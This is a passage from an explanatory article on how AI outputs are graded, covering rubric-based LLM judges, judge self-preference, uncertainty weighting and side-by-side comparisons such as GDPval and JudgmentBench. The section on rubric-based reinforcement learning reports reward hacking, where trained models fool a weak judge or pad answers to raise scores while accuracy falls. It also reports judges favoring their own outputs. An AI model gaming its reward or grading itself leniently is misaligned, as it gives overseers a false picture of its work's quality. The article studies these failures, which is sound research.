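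This is probably because most criteria reward content, and padding doesn't remove any. A contract memo with two extra pages on the history of pumps would lose no points unless the rubric had a criterion for relevance.

The better result for reversed sentences may have a similar limit, since a reversed sentence that no criterion covers may cost nothing.

All three edits test for false passes. An edit that replaced one good solution with another, such as repaying the bank instead of asking for its consent, would test for false fails.

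### Two levels or three, and how much detail

A benchmark maker must also choose which verdicts the judge can give. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025) tested this choice on a benchmark of research reports with 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Three LLM judges marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and nine experts graded the same 303 reports. To get two-level verdicts, the paper counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

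They measured agreement with F1, which they calculated separately for each kind of verdict:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "satisfied", precision is the fraction of the judge's "satisfied" verdicts that the experts agreed with, and recall is the fraction of the experts' "satisfied" verdicts that the judge also gave. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each kind of verdict. Macro F1 ranged from .72 to .76 with two levels and from .53 to .57 with three.

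Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating systems better, and the three systems they tested ranked in the same order with or without it. But the drop in agreement is weaker evidence of ambiguity than it looks. If every verdict were equally common, random guessing would score about .50 with two levels and .33 with three, and the judges would beat it by a similar margin under both schemes.

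The wording of the criteria had a clearer effect. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised two-level agreement by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model expand the criteria with qualifiers and further examples lowered it by 19 to 22 points, to between .51 and .56. Sharma and colleagues think the expansion changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis, which would mean the judge and the experts applied different criteria.

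*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) also found that, in essay scoring and instruction following, adding representative examples and context to rubrics increased agreement between LLM judges and people, while making the criteria more complex reduced it.

Examples can also narrow a criterion. If the criterion asks for "a step that protects the company (e.g., the bank's written consent)", a judge may fail memo B because it proposes repaying the loan instead. If few answers take such a route, average agreement can rise even though the judge grades those answers less accurately.

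### Professionals' verdicts and the judge's own family

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges with professionals on 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The professionals wrote the criteria and then applied them to answers from OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, giving 7,347 verdicts. When two more professionals applied the criteria again in 1,127 of these cases, agreement was very high (Fleiss' kappa was .912, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

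The kind of criterion helps explain this. One criterion, for example, is whether a finance memo states that breaching a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. A professional can check that far more easily than whether the memo's advice is sound.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge, with a macro F1 of 79.2% on the half of the data used to test judges. Wang and colleagues also measured whether each judge favored particular models. For each of three models, they subtracted the share of criteria the professionals marked as met from the share the judge marked as met. The bias index is the gap between the highest and lowest of these differences. The figures below are in percentage points.

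| Judge | o3's answers | DeepSeek R1's answers | Grok 4's answers | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.1 | +2.8 | +2.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | −0.5 | −5.6 | −5.0 | 5.1 |
| Grok 4 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +1.8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −11.6 | −9.3 | −8.8 | 2.8 |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 was about 5 points more generous to answers from o3, another OpenAI model, than to the rest. Neither Grok 4 nor DeepSeek R1 was most generous to its own answers. DeepSeek R1 was about 10 points too harsh on all models, which the index doesn't measure. Uniform harshness matters little for a ranking, but it matters a lot if the benchmark has a pass mark.

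Some LLM judges are much harsher than human annotators. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three judges with human annotators in checking research plans against rubrics. The judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the annotators' "unmet" marks but only 22% to 49% of their "met" marks, probably because the judges were less willing to accept partial fulfilment. A judge like this would wrongly fail many criteria even with a good rubric.

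*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests whether LLM judges favor their own outputs. It first uses criteria that code can check, such as "no commas", so the correct verdict is known. Even then, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark a criterion as met when the output had failed it if they had written the output themselves.

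Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference on HealthBench and found that the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points. Llama 4 Maverick, however, was less likely to overrate its own answers than those of unrelated models.

The bias affected penalty items more than positive criteria. If a judge overlooks its own model's faults, that model avoids deductions that its rivals receive. A majority vote among judges from different companies reduced the bias on the code-checked criteria but didn't remove it.

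### Does splitting help?

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, tested five ways of using a rubric to get one overall score:

- Single rubric: the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a score in one call.
- List of items: the judge checks one item per call, and software adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition: a model breaks the rubric into smaller weighted criteria, which the judge scores.
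- Metaprompting: a model rewrites the rubric with more structure and guidance.
- Prompt optimization: software revises the instructions to reduce errors on artificial examples.

The test material was 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology techniques and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA. Dev and colleagues measured the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' as a percentage of the scale. If an agent's record deserves 5 out of 6 and the judge gives it 4, the error is 17%. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

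| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6% | 23.5% | – | – |
| List of items | – | – | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Metaprompting | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| Prompt optimization | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |

Neither form of splitting beat the single rubric with this judge. The main exception among the five judges was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, whose error on the biology answers fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when it checked one item at a time. Two other small models also improved on that set, but the gains were small enough that they could be due to chance.

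Other researchers favor judging criteria separately. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026) argue in *Prosa* that deciding on one criterion is easier for a judge than combining many qualities into one number, and that separate verdicts show the reasons for a score. Han and Kim report that, in the study of rubric modifications, giving each criterion its own call tended to improve agreement with people.

Much of the conflict arises because these studies split different things. For decomposition, RAND had a model invent new subcriteria, then tuned their weights on artificial examples. The result had to match a single score that experts gave to the whole response, so poor subcriteria made splitting itself look poor. On the harmful requests, the method produced three criteria with three parts each for what is nearly one question, whether the model helped. A benchmark avoids both problems if its experts write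 separate criteria and check the judge's verdict on each.

Dev and colleagues suggest that small judge models struggle with several criteria in one prompt, while larger ones manage. They did not test reasoning models, and newer judges may have even less need for the criteria to be split into separate prompts.

A judge that scores each criterion separately can also miss what an answer lacks as a whole. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of rubrics, cite a study in which judges with a detailed rubric did better on tasks that demand completeness when they judged the answer as a whole. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested judges that split the answer, rather than the rubric, into parts. Judging the whole answer was 7 to 16 points more accurate on one dataset, but splitting it was at least as accurate on another.

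Separate calls are therefore worth trying for a rubric like the contract memo's if the judge is a small model and a lawyer wrote the criteria. The evidence gives little reason to have a model split a lawyer's criterion into smaller ones.

### Mistakes that judges share

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this by comparing LLM judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. Despite the difference in design, when one of the decision models, Jev, was most confident and wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. If the errors were independent, they would have matched about half the time.

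This weakens the case for majority voting, which reduces errors much less when judges tend to make the same ones.

On all seven test sets with graded scales, the LLM judges agreed with one another more than with people. On one set of chatbot replies, always predicting the same rating matched the human label 60.0% of the time, while the three judges did so between 39% and 55% of the time.

The human labels may be part of the reason. On six of the seven sets, the LLM judges gave lower ratings than the human raters did, possibly because the raters followed conventions that the written rubric left out. If so, showing the judges examples of the raters' grading might help them apply those conventions.

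### Calibrating judges with graded examples

ByteDance's Seed team used a judging method called ShotJudge for *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and education. Most tasks have 15 to 40 criteria. ShotJudge adds examples that human experts have already graded to the LLM judge's prompt. These examples show how strictly the experts applied the criteria, which gives the judge a reference for grading new answers.

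For the contract memo, a lawyer could grade memos B and C and explain that repaying the bank meets the criterion but relying on the bank's silence doesn't. These examples would address two mistakes that a short criterion allows. There is some reason to expect an improvement, given the earlier finding that representative examples bring judges' grades closer to people's.

If every memo the lawyer passes asks for the bank's consent, the examples may make the judge stricter about memos that solve the problem another way. Including good work with an unusual solution would reduce this risk. The method also needs expert time for each kind of task with its own grading conventions, so it saves less labor than a judge that works from the rubric alone.

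### Reporting how certain each verdict is

An ordinary rubric score gives the same weight to a verdict the judge could easily have reversed as to one that was never in doubt. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang et al., October 2026) proposes a way to distinguish the two without raising the judge's temperature. The judge grades each criterion in six wordings with the same meaning. If five of the six produce a pass, the average verdict is 5/6 and the majority verdict is 1, so the distance between them, s, is 1/6. If all six agree, s is zero.

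Pan and colleagues then use about 2,000 labeled cases to find out how much such a distance matters. For each labeled case, they calculate the distance between the judge's average verdict and the correct one. A new verdict gets the value

p = (1 + labeled cases with a distance of at least s) / (1 + labeled cases)

Suppose 399 of 1,999 labeled cases have a distance of 1/6 or more. The five-to-one verdict then gets a p of 400/2,000, or 0.2, while a unanimous verdict gets 1. Each criterion's weight is its p, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

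They tested these weights with three judges on five sets of answer pairs. In every case, the judges picked the better answer more often with these weights than with equal weights, by 1.5 to 13.4 points. With rubrics a model had written for RubricBench, though, the gain was only about 1 point, and accuracy stayed between 51% and 57%.

The method has two limitations for knowledge-work benchmarks. If a judge is wrong in all six wordings, the method still gives its mistake full weight, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that confident mistakes are common. The method also gives less weight to criteria that are hard to judge. In the contract memo, the soundness of the bank advice is probably the hardest criterion to judge and also the most important. The page limit is the easiest to judge, so the method would give it more weight and the advice less.

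A benchmark maker can avoid the second problem by keeping the expert's weights and publishing the uncertainty separately. Suppose a memo clearly earns 10 of its 16 points, but six runs of the judge split four to two on whether it earns another 3 for the lease advice. The maker could report the score as a range from 10 to 13 and send the disputed verdict to a lawyer. *Pinned and Still Unstable* likewise recommends rerunning the judge a few times, using judges from more than one model family, and publishing scores with their uncertainty.

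### Training a model on rubric scores

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a task, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Anything that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it improves the answer. A rubric that RIFT would label "hackable" therefore does more damage in training than in a single evaluation.

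*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes fooling the judge from exploiting the rubric. Researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) grading its answers. Three leading models from different companies, none of them used in training, then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

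To see whether the model was fooling its judge, the researchers looked at criteria that the judge had only just begun to mark as met. They calculated the share that all three outside judges rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, early in training | 39% | 63% |
| Weak, late in training | 65% | 75% |
| Strong, throughout | 15% to 21% | 19% to 28% |

When the weak judge provided the training score, that score kept rising while the outside judges' scores leveled off. The weak judge's typical mistakes were passing a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, crediting claims the answer only implied, and accepting a statement on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake, but about a seventh as many.

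A better judge did not solve the second problem. The researchers compared the original medical model with the version trained using the strong judge. The three outside judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without a rubric.

On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers were about 1.1 points more complete but 0.9 points less accurate, 1.1 less relevant and 2.9 less concise. The rubrics help to explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded correctness or leaving something out. Answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Irrelevant padding exposed the same weakness in HealthBench and WildBench, but here training pushed the model towards exploiting it.

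The independent measure is still a panel of language models, which could share a bias. Earlier studies have found that LLM judges favor long answers, but that bias would have helped the trained model, so it can't explain the result. The researchers trained each version only once, and the link between the rubrics' weights and the decline is a correlation.

A second experiment found an even wider split. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used rubric scores to train models for medical consultations, then tested them on criteria held out from training. The answers' coverage of relevant content rose by 5 points, while their appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting level. This happened at both model sizes and in every repetition. Two judges from different companies compared answers from before and after this training without a rubric. Both preferred the earlier answers,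 one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

Some of the decline can be visible in the rubric scores. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) grouped criteria by the quality they measure and found that some groups' scores fell while the total rose. Models favored qualities that many criteria covered, much as splitting a topic into more criteria can give it extra weight in a flat rubric. Xia and colleagues compared answers separately on each quality, which made the improvements more stable. They also used overall preferences between answers to find qualities that the rubric had missed.

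*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out criteria at random during training, so that the model can't rely on satisfying the same ones every time. It tracks the problem by having a stronger judge from another model family regrade the model's answers every 20 training steps. A growing gap between the two judges' scores shows that the model is learning the training judge's preferences. The comparison doesn't reveal faults that the rubric omits, since both judges use the same rubric.

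Rubric training can still improve abilities that the rubric doesn't directly measure. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B on chat and science rubrics, then tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with fixed answers. The model scored 55.1% when every verdict counted equally in training and 65.7% when uncertain verdicts counted less.

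## Side-by-side comparison as an alternative to rubrics

In the experiments on rubric training, judges compared two answers without a rubric, which revealed gaps in the rubrics. A benchmark can also use this procedure, called comparative judgment, as its main grading method. A grader reads two outputs for the same task and decides which is better, without scoring either one or checking it against a list. Software then turns many such decisions into a ranking.

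*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces side-by-side comparison to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they rate one thing alone. Thurstone assumed that a person's impression of an object varies from one occasion to the next. People will therefore often disagree about which of two objects is better if they are close in quality, but nearly everyone will make the same choice if they are far apart. The share of people who prefer one object thus indicates how far apart the two are in quality. Education researchers later used this idea to grade essays.

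Comparison also removes the effect of differences in strictness between graders. One partner might score two contract memos 4 and 6 while another scores them 7 and 9, but both prefer the second memo.

### How choices become a ranking

Suppose 15 lawyers compare three of the invented memos about the bank loan. Memo A advises getting the bank's written consent, memo B advises repaying the loan on the day of the sale, and memo C wrongly treats the bank's silence as consent.

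| Comparison | Lawyers who prefer the first | Lawyers who prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 10 | 5 |
| B against C | 10 | 5 |
| A against C | 12 | 3 |

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each memo a strength s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly. Memo A should beat memo B in 4/6 of comparisons, which is 10 out of 15, and memo C in 4/5, which is 12 out of 15. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. Researchers often write s as e^θ and make the θ values add up to zero, which gives 0.69, 0 and −0.69 here.

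The model can also predict the result of a comparison that nobody made. If the lawyers had never compared A with C, the other two results would still imply odds of 4 to 1 in favor of A. Twenty memos form 190 pairs, but a panel can skip many of them as long as a chain of comparisons links every memo to every other.

Real choices rarely match any set of strengths exactly. If only 9 lawyers had preferred A to C, no set of strengths would reproduce all three results. Software then finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. In this example, those strengths imply that A beats B 59% of the time and C 68% of the time, while the actual figures would be 67% and 60%.

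Leaderboards usually convert strengths to Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Doubling a memo's strength adds about 120 points. If the benchmark maker fixes memo B at 1600, memo A gets about 1720 and memo C about 1480.

### Credit for work that nobody foresaw

Memo B failed the tight criterion because the rubric's author had thought only of asking for consent. A lawyer who compares memo B with memo D, which says only that the loan needs careful management, can prefer B because it solves the problem, even if nobody thought of repayment beforehand. Comparison also lets graders credit qualities that Sadler thought teachers could recognize but not describe.

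The lawyer still has to recognize good work. The grader who failed memo B under the middle criterion might reject it in a comparison too. Comparison removes errors caused by a fixed list, but not those caused by the grader's knowledge and habits. Graders comparing outputs can also give credit for things that shouldn't count, such as length or an attractive layout.

### GDPval: comparing models with professionals

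*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a wide range of office work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and each task comes with a professional's deliverable. OpenAI published the instructions and files for 220 of the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average.

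One public task is to make a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The plan must show where five musicians stand, with their microphones, amplifiers and monitors, beside numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Code could check some of the labels, but a stage crew also needs to read the plan quickly, and many layouts would work.

An expert in the occupation sees the instruction, the files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables. For the main results, OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time.

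In the original results, experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. OpenAI's updated results put the leading model at roughly 74%. Both figures count ties as successes. Epoch AI charts wins alone by default and offers wins plus ties as an option. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40% is level with the professionals, but it scores 40% if only wins count and 60% if ties are included.

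The experts also noticed faults that a rubric's author might not have listed. Over half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, which a rubric written from the task alone would be unlikely to mention, although a broad criterion about presentation could cover them. Prompting the model to render its files and inspect the pages eliminated the squares and, along with other formatting advice, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

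Formatting may also partly explain why Claude Opus 4.1 did much better on some file types than others. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that it won 14% of its comparisons on plain text and 46% on PDFs. But different occupations produce different types of files, so the gap doesn't show how much the experts cared about appearance.

The blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI removed the models' names from the file names but not from the text, where Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

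### The automated grader and the ratings of late 2026

Because experts are so expensive, OpenAI also trained a model to make the comparisons. To measure its agreement with an expert, Patwardhan and colleagues record each verdict as 1 for the model's work, 0 for the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Then

agreement = 1 − |expert's verdict − grader's verdict|

averaged over all comparisons. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Flipping a coin would score 50% on this measure, so the grader achieved about three-quarters of the agreement above chance that another expert would.

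Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, so the average overstates how often the grader agrees with experts on stronger models. If experts prefer the professional in 85% of comparisons and never call a tie, a grader that always picks the professional will agree with them 85% of the time. The grader, which is based on GPT-5, also agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's own capable models. OpenAI recommends expert comparison and doesn't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

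Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark on the public tasks and compares models with each other instead of with professionals. For each comparison, it picks one judge from a panel of three LLMs. It fits the ratings with Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley-Terry model that also estimates how reliable each judge is (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). It fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600.

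By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* put Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The confidence intervals of the first six entries overlap, so their order is uncertain. On the usual Elo scale, Claude Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons.

A rating of 1866 doesn't show whether the work is better than a professional's, because no professional has a rating. Artificial Analysis could find out by entering the professionals' deliverables as another competitor.

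Even a good side-by-side comparison covers only the deliverable. Hua and colleagues discuss a GDPval task that asks for a tool to assess the risk of applicants for federal grants. Experts judge the finished tool, but nobody uses it to review an application. GDPval's public set also contains only five tasks per occupation, which is very little evidence about a whole occupation.

### JudgmentBench: lawyers try both methods

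GDPval shows that a benchmark can use side-by-side comparisons for grading, but not that comparisons grade better than a rubric would. In JudgmentBench, first released in May 2026, lawyers used both methods on the same 30 legal tasks.

The tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private set of 100 tasks that the legal AI company Harvey compiled in 2024. Former lawyers at large firms wrote the tasks. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each one, and other experts reviewed the rubrics. Answers gain points for structure, style and substance, and lose points for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. The rubrics for the 30 tasks have between 2 and 26 criteria. One task, to identify which provisions of a services agreement a change of control would trigger, closely resembles the contract memo. Its rubric has three criteria.

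Testing two grading methods requires a standard that doesn't come from either. Yang and colleagues created one by having Claude Opus 4.6 write at three levels of quality. Each prompt asked for the same level, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience judged the resulting differences realistic. They were fairly subtle, since GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent output to the good one in 69 of 100 comparisons. Yang and colleagues rejected some methods that produced clearer differences because those might have made comparison too easy.

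The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyer then used the other method on the next task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Result | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
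| Individual judgments that favored the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For the first row, Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgments on each task and compared the resulting order with the intended one. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means they are reversed. In the second row, each judgment is treated separately, and a tied pair of rubric scores counts as half.

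The first row makes individual lawyers look more accurate than they were, because it pools the choices of about 17 lawyers for each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently makes the intended choice two-thirds of the time, the majority will do so 92% of the time, which is close to the 91% of pairs that the pooled comparisons put in the intended order. A benchmark that relied on one lawyer per comparison would get the 66.9% accuracy rather than the 0.908.

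Pooling improved the rubric results much less. Averaged scores put 57% of the pairs in the intended order, which is close enough to 50% that it could be chance. As with memo B under the tight criterion, adding graders doesn't help if the rubric gives points for the wrong things.

LLM judges showed the same pattern. All eight that Yang and colleagues tested made the intended choice more often when comparing side by side than when using a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 89.0% of its comparisons but only 46.5% of its rubric judgments.

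### Ties and deductions

The lawyers' rubric scores recovered so little of the intended order mainly because most criteria didn't separate the levels. Yang and colleagues compared the scores of outputs from different levels on each criterion that awards points, and about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Between excellent and intermediate outputs, the excellent one got more points in 14.1% of comparisons, the same in 75.4% and fewer in 10.5%.

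The contract memo shows how this can happen. If every memo names the three contracts, the criterion for naming them gives every memo the same points, even if one explains the bank's rights far better. Total scores in JudgmentBench were spread widely rather than clustered near the maximum, but they varied mostly for reasons unrelated to the intended level.

For GPT-5.4, penalties were a further problem:

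| Average points from GPT-5.4 | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Deducted | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

Better outputs earned more but also lost more, which left the excellent ones with the lowest total. Yang and colleagues then removed the deductions and checked how often the higher level had the higher average score on a task:

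| Pair of levels | GPT-5.4, with deductions | GPT-5.4, without | Lawyers, with deductions | Lawyers, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and intermediate | 50% | 73% | 60% | 63% |
| Excellent and good | 23% | 57% | 53% | 53% |
| Excellent and intermediate | 37% | 83% | 57% | 63% |

Removing the deductions changed the lawyers' results little, so deductions can't explain those results, but they explain much of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 had instructions to count every occurrence of a fault, and excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. The average deduction was only 58% larger for excellent outputs, so GPT-5.4 seems to have found fewer faults per word in them, even though it took off more points. The deductions may still have been correct, since a longer memo can contain more false statements.

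### Length, and other doubts about the result

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the output with the higher intended quality level was also the longer one. Always picking the longer output would have given a much higher recovery rate than the lawyers achieved, so a high rate like Claude Opus 4.8's could partly reflect a bias toward longer outputs.

Yang and colleagues tested this by bringing back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. The researchers kept each excellent output and generated a new lower-level one to compare it with. The new one was longer than the excellent output by as many words as the old one had been shorter. For example, if the excellent output had 1,500 words and the original intermediate one had 900, the new one would have about 2,100.

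| Excellent output against | Chosen when longer | Chosen when shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both combined | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Once the excellent output was the shorter one, the lawyers usually preferred its rival. A simple model separates the effect of length, L, from that of everything else, Q:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. Under this model, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent output 57.0% of the time if both outputs had been equally long.

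That is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 300 pairs were a subset and rubric scores may also depend on length. Still, the advantage of side-by-side comparison could be much smaller than the main results suggest.

The experiment also doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because the longer replacements may have contained more useful analysis. In the original data, lawyers chose the higher level about as often in the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in length (65.7%) as in the quarter with the smallest (64.0%).

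The speed of the comparisons adds to the doubt, because a lawyer who decides quickly may be relying on visible signs of effort. The lawyers' median time was under two minutes, whereas GDPval's experts took over an hour to compare two deliverables. However, the work the lawyers compared was often shorter, and each lawyer saw the same three outputs in all three comparisons, which saved some reading.

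The results by experience are also puzzling. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice made the intended choice about 74% of the time, and those with 20 years or more about 56%. If the constructed levels matched real legal quality, the most senior lawyers should have made the intended choice at least as often as the others. That group had only seven lawyers, so the gap is a reason to be cautious about the constructed levels but doesn't establish that they are wrong.

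Setting all six qualities to the same level also made the test artificial, since real memos can be thorough but unclear, or decisive but imprecise. Yang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 grade 1,500 pairs of outputs with mixed levels. It favored the output with the higher average level 58% of the time in side-by-side comparison and 45% with rubrics. Comparison therefore kept its advantage with that judge, but lawyers didn't grade the mixed outputs.

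Finally, a rubric with more criteria about depth and judgment might have separated the levels. Harvey's experts didn't write their rubrics to detect these six qualities. In a sample of five rubrics, four-fifths of the items related to at least one of the qualities, but mostly to completeness. The rubrics may also have been right to give some outputs equal scores. If a client needs three facts and both memos supply them, a deeper discussion may add little.

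JudgmentBench is therefore good evidence that comparison recovered this constructed order better than these rubrics did, but much weaker evidence that comparison measures legal quality better in general. It also doesn't test whether comparison gives more credit to unanticipated outputs, because the levels differed in how well a memo did the task, not in whether its approach was unusual.

### Reasons, standards and pass marks

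When the lawyer only chooses between two memos, the developer of the losing system can't tell whether the lawyer disliked the memo's advice about the bank or its headings, whereas a rubric shows which criteria the memo missed. GDPval partly solved this by asking experts to justify their rankings. OpenAI sorted the justifications and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow instructions fully, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. But collecting reasons takes more expert time, and the experts may not mention the same qualities.

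Comparison also has no absolute standard. Memo C may beat memo D even if neither is safe to use. If every system improves by the same amount, their relative ratings stay the same. Benchmark makers can anchor the scale by holding one system's rating constant, but that choice is partly arbitrary and may change. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored its ratings to keep them more stable as new models arrived. The later version 2.1 shifted the ratings again but largely preserved their order.

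GDPval's professional deliverables are a more meaningful reference point, but losing to one doesn't make a deliverable unusable. OpenAI asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losses. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the expert preferred the model's work. The remaining 48% or so were for work that was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. Treating every loss as a failure would therefore wrongly fail many acceptable deliverables.

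An output that beats the professional's version may still be unusable, because that version may itself have serious faults. A benchmark maker could set a pass mark by having experts choose a reference memo that is only just good enough to send to a client, then passing any output that beats it. The experts would first have to agree on the memo, and graders might still prefer a polished output with one fatal error.

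### Using both methods

The two methods have different strengths, so combining them is attractive. Graders can use code or a rubric to check the requirements everyone agrees on, and side-by-side comparison to judge the rest.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* combines rubrics with side-by-side comparison. Its 91 tasks come from four business projects that each run for several weeks and require spreadsheets, presentations, memos and similar products. Binary rubric checks cover whether the system followed the instructions, found requirements scattered across the files, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. LLM judges then compare pairs of submissions twice, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. Separating the two comparisons gives a developer some idea of why a system lost.

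Artificial Analysis turns the rubric results into simulated matches between models to combine all three parts in one Elo rating. In early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1811, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1781. The combined rating makes ranking easy but discards the rubric's absolute standard. Two models can have the same rating whether they both fail most of the checks or both pass nearly all of them. Better presentation can also make up for a missed requirement. Publishing the rubric pass rate beside the rating would reveal both problems. Thoroughness is one of the criteria for comparing analysis, so the comparison could favor longer submissions, as JudgmentBench's lawyers may have done.

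A benchmark maker who wants to know whether work is usable could apply gates before comparing anything. For example, Artificial Analysis' version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark gives no credit to a deliverable that contains a serious invented fact, even if it meets every rubric criterion. The contract memo's gate against completing the sale too early would remove memo C. Lawyers would then compare memos A, B and D, and nobody would need to list repayment as an acceptable answer in advance.

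Yang and colleagues suggest giving graders a rubric to guide their comparison instead of using it to assign scores. A lawyer who has just read a reminder about the bank's deadline is less likely to overlook the deadline, but may also pay less attention to qualities the reminder doesn't mention. The benchmark maker could test for this by having some lawyers choose before they see the rubric and others after.

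Comparison can also help repair a rubric. If lawyers repeatedly prefer a memo with a lower rubric score, the rubric's author can read both memos and look for the cause. The rubric may lack a criterion or have the wrong weights, or the lawyers may have favored the longer memo. Generating another pair with the lengths reversed, as Yang and colleagues did, would help the author tell these explanations apart before changing any criteria.
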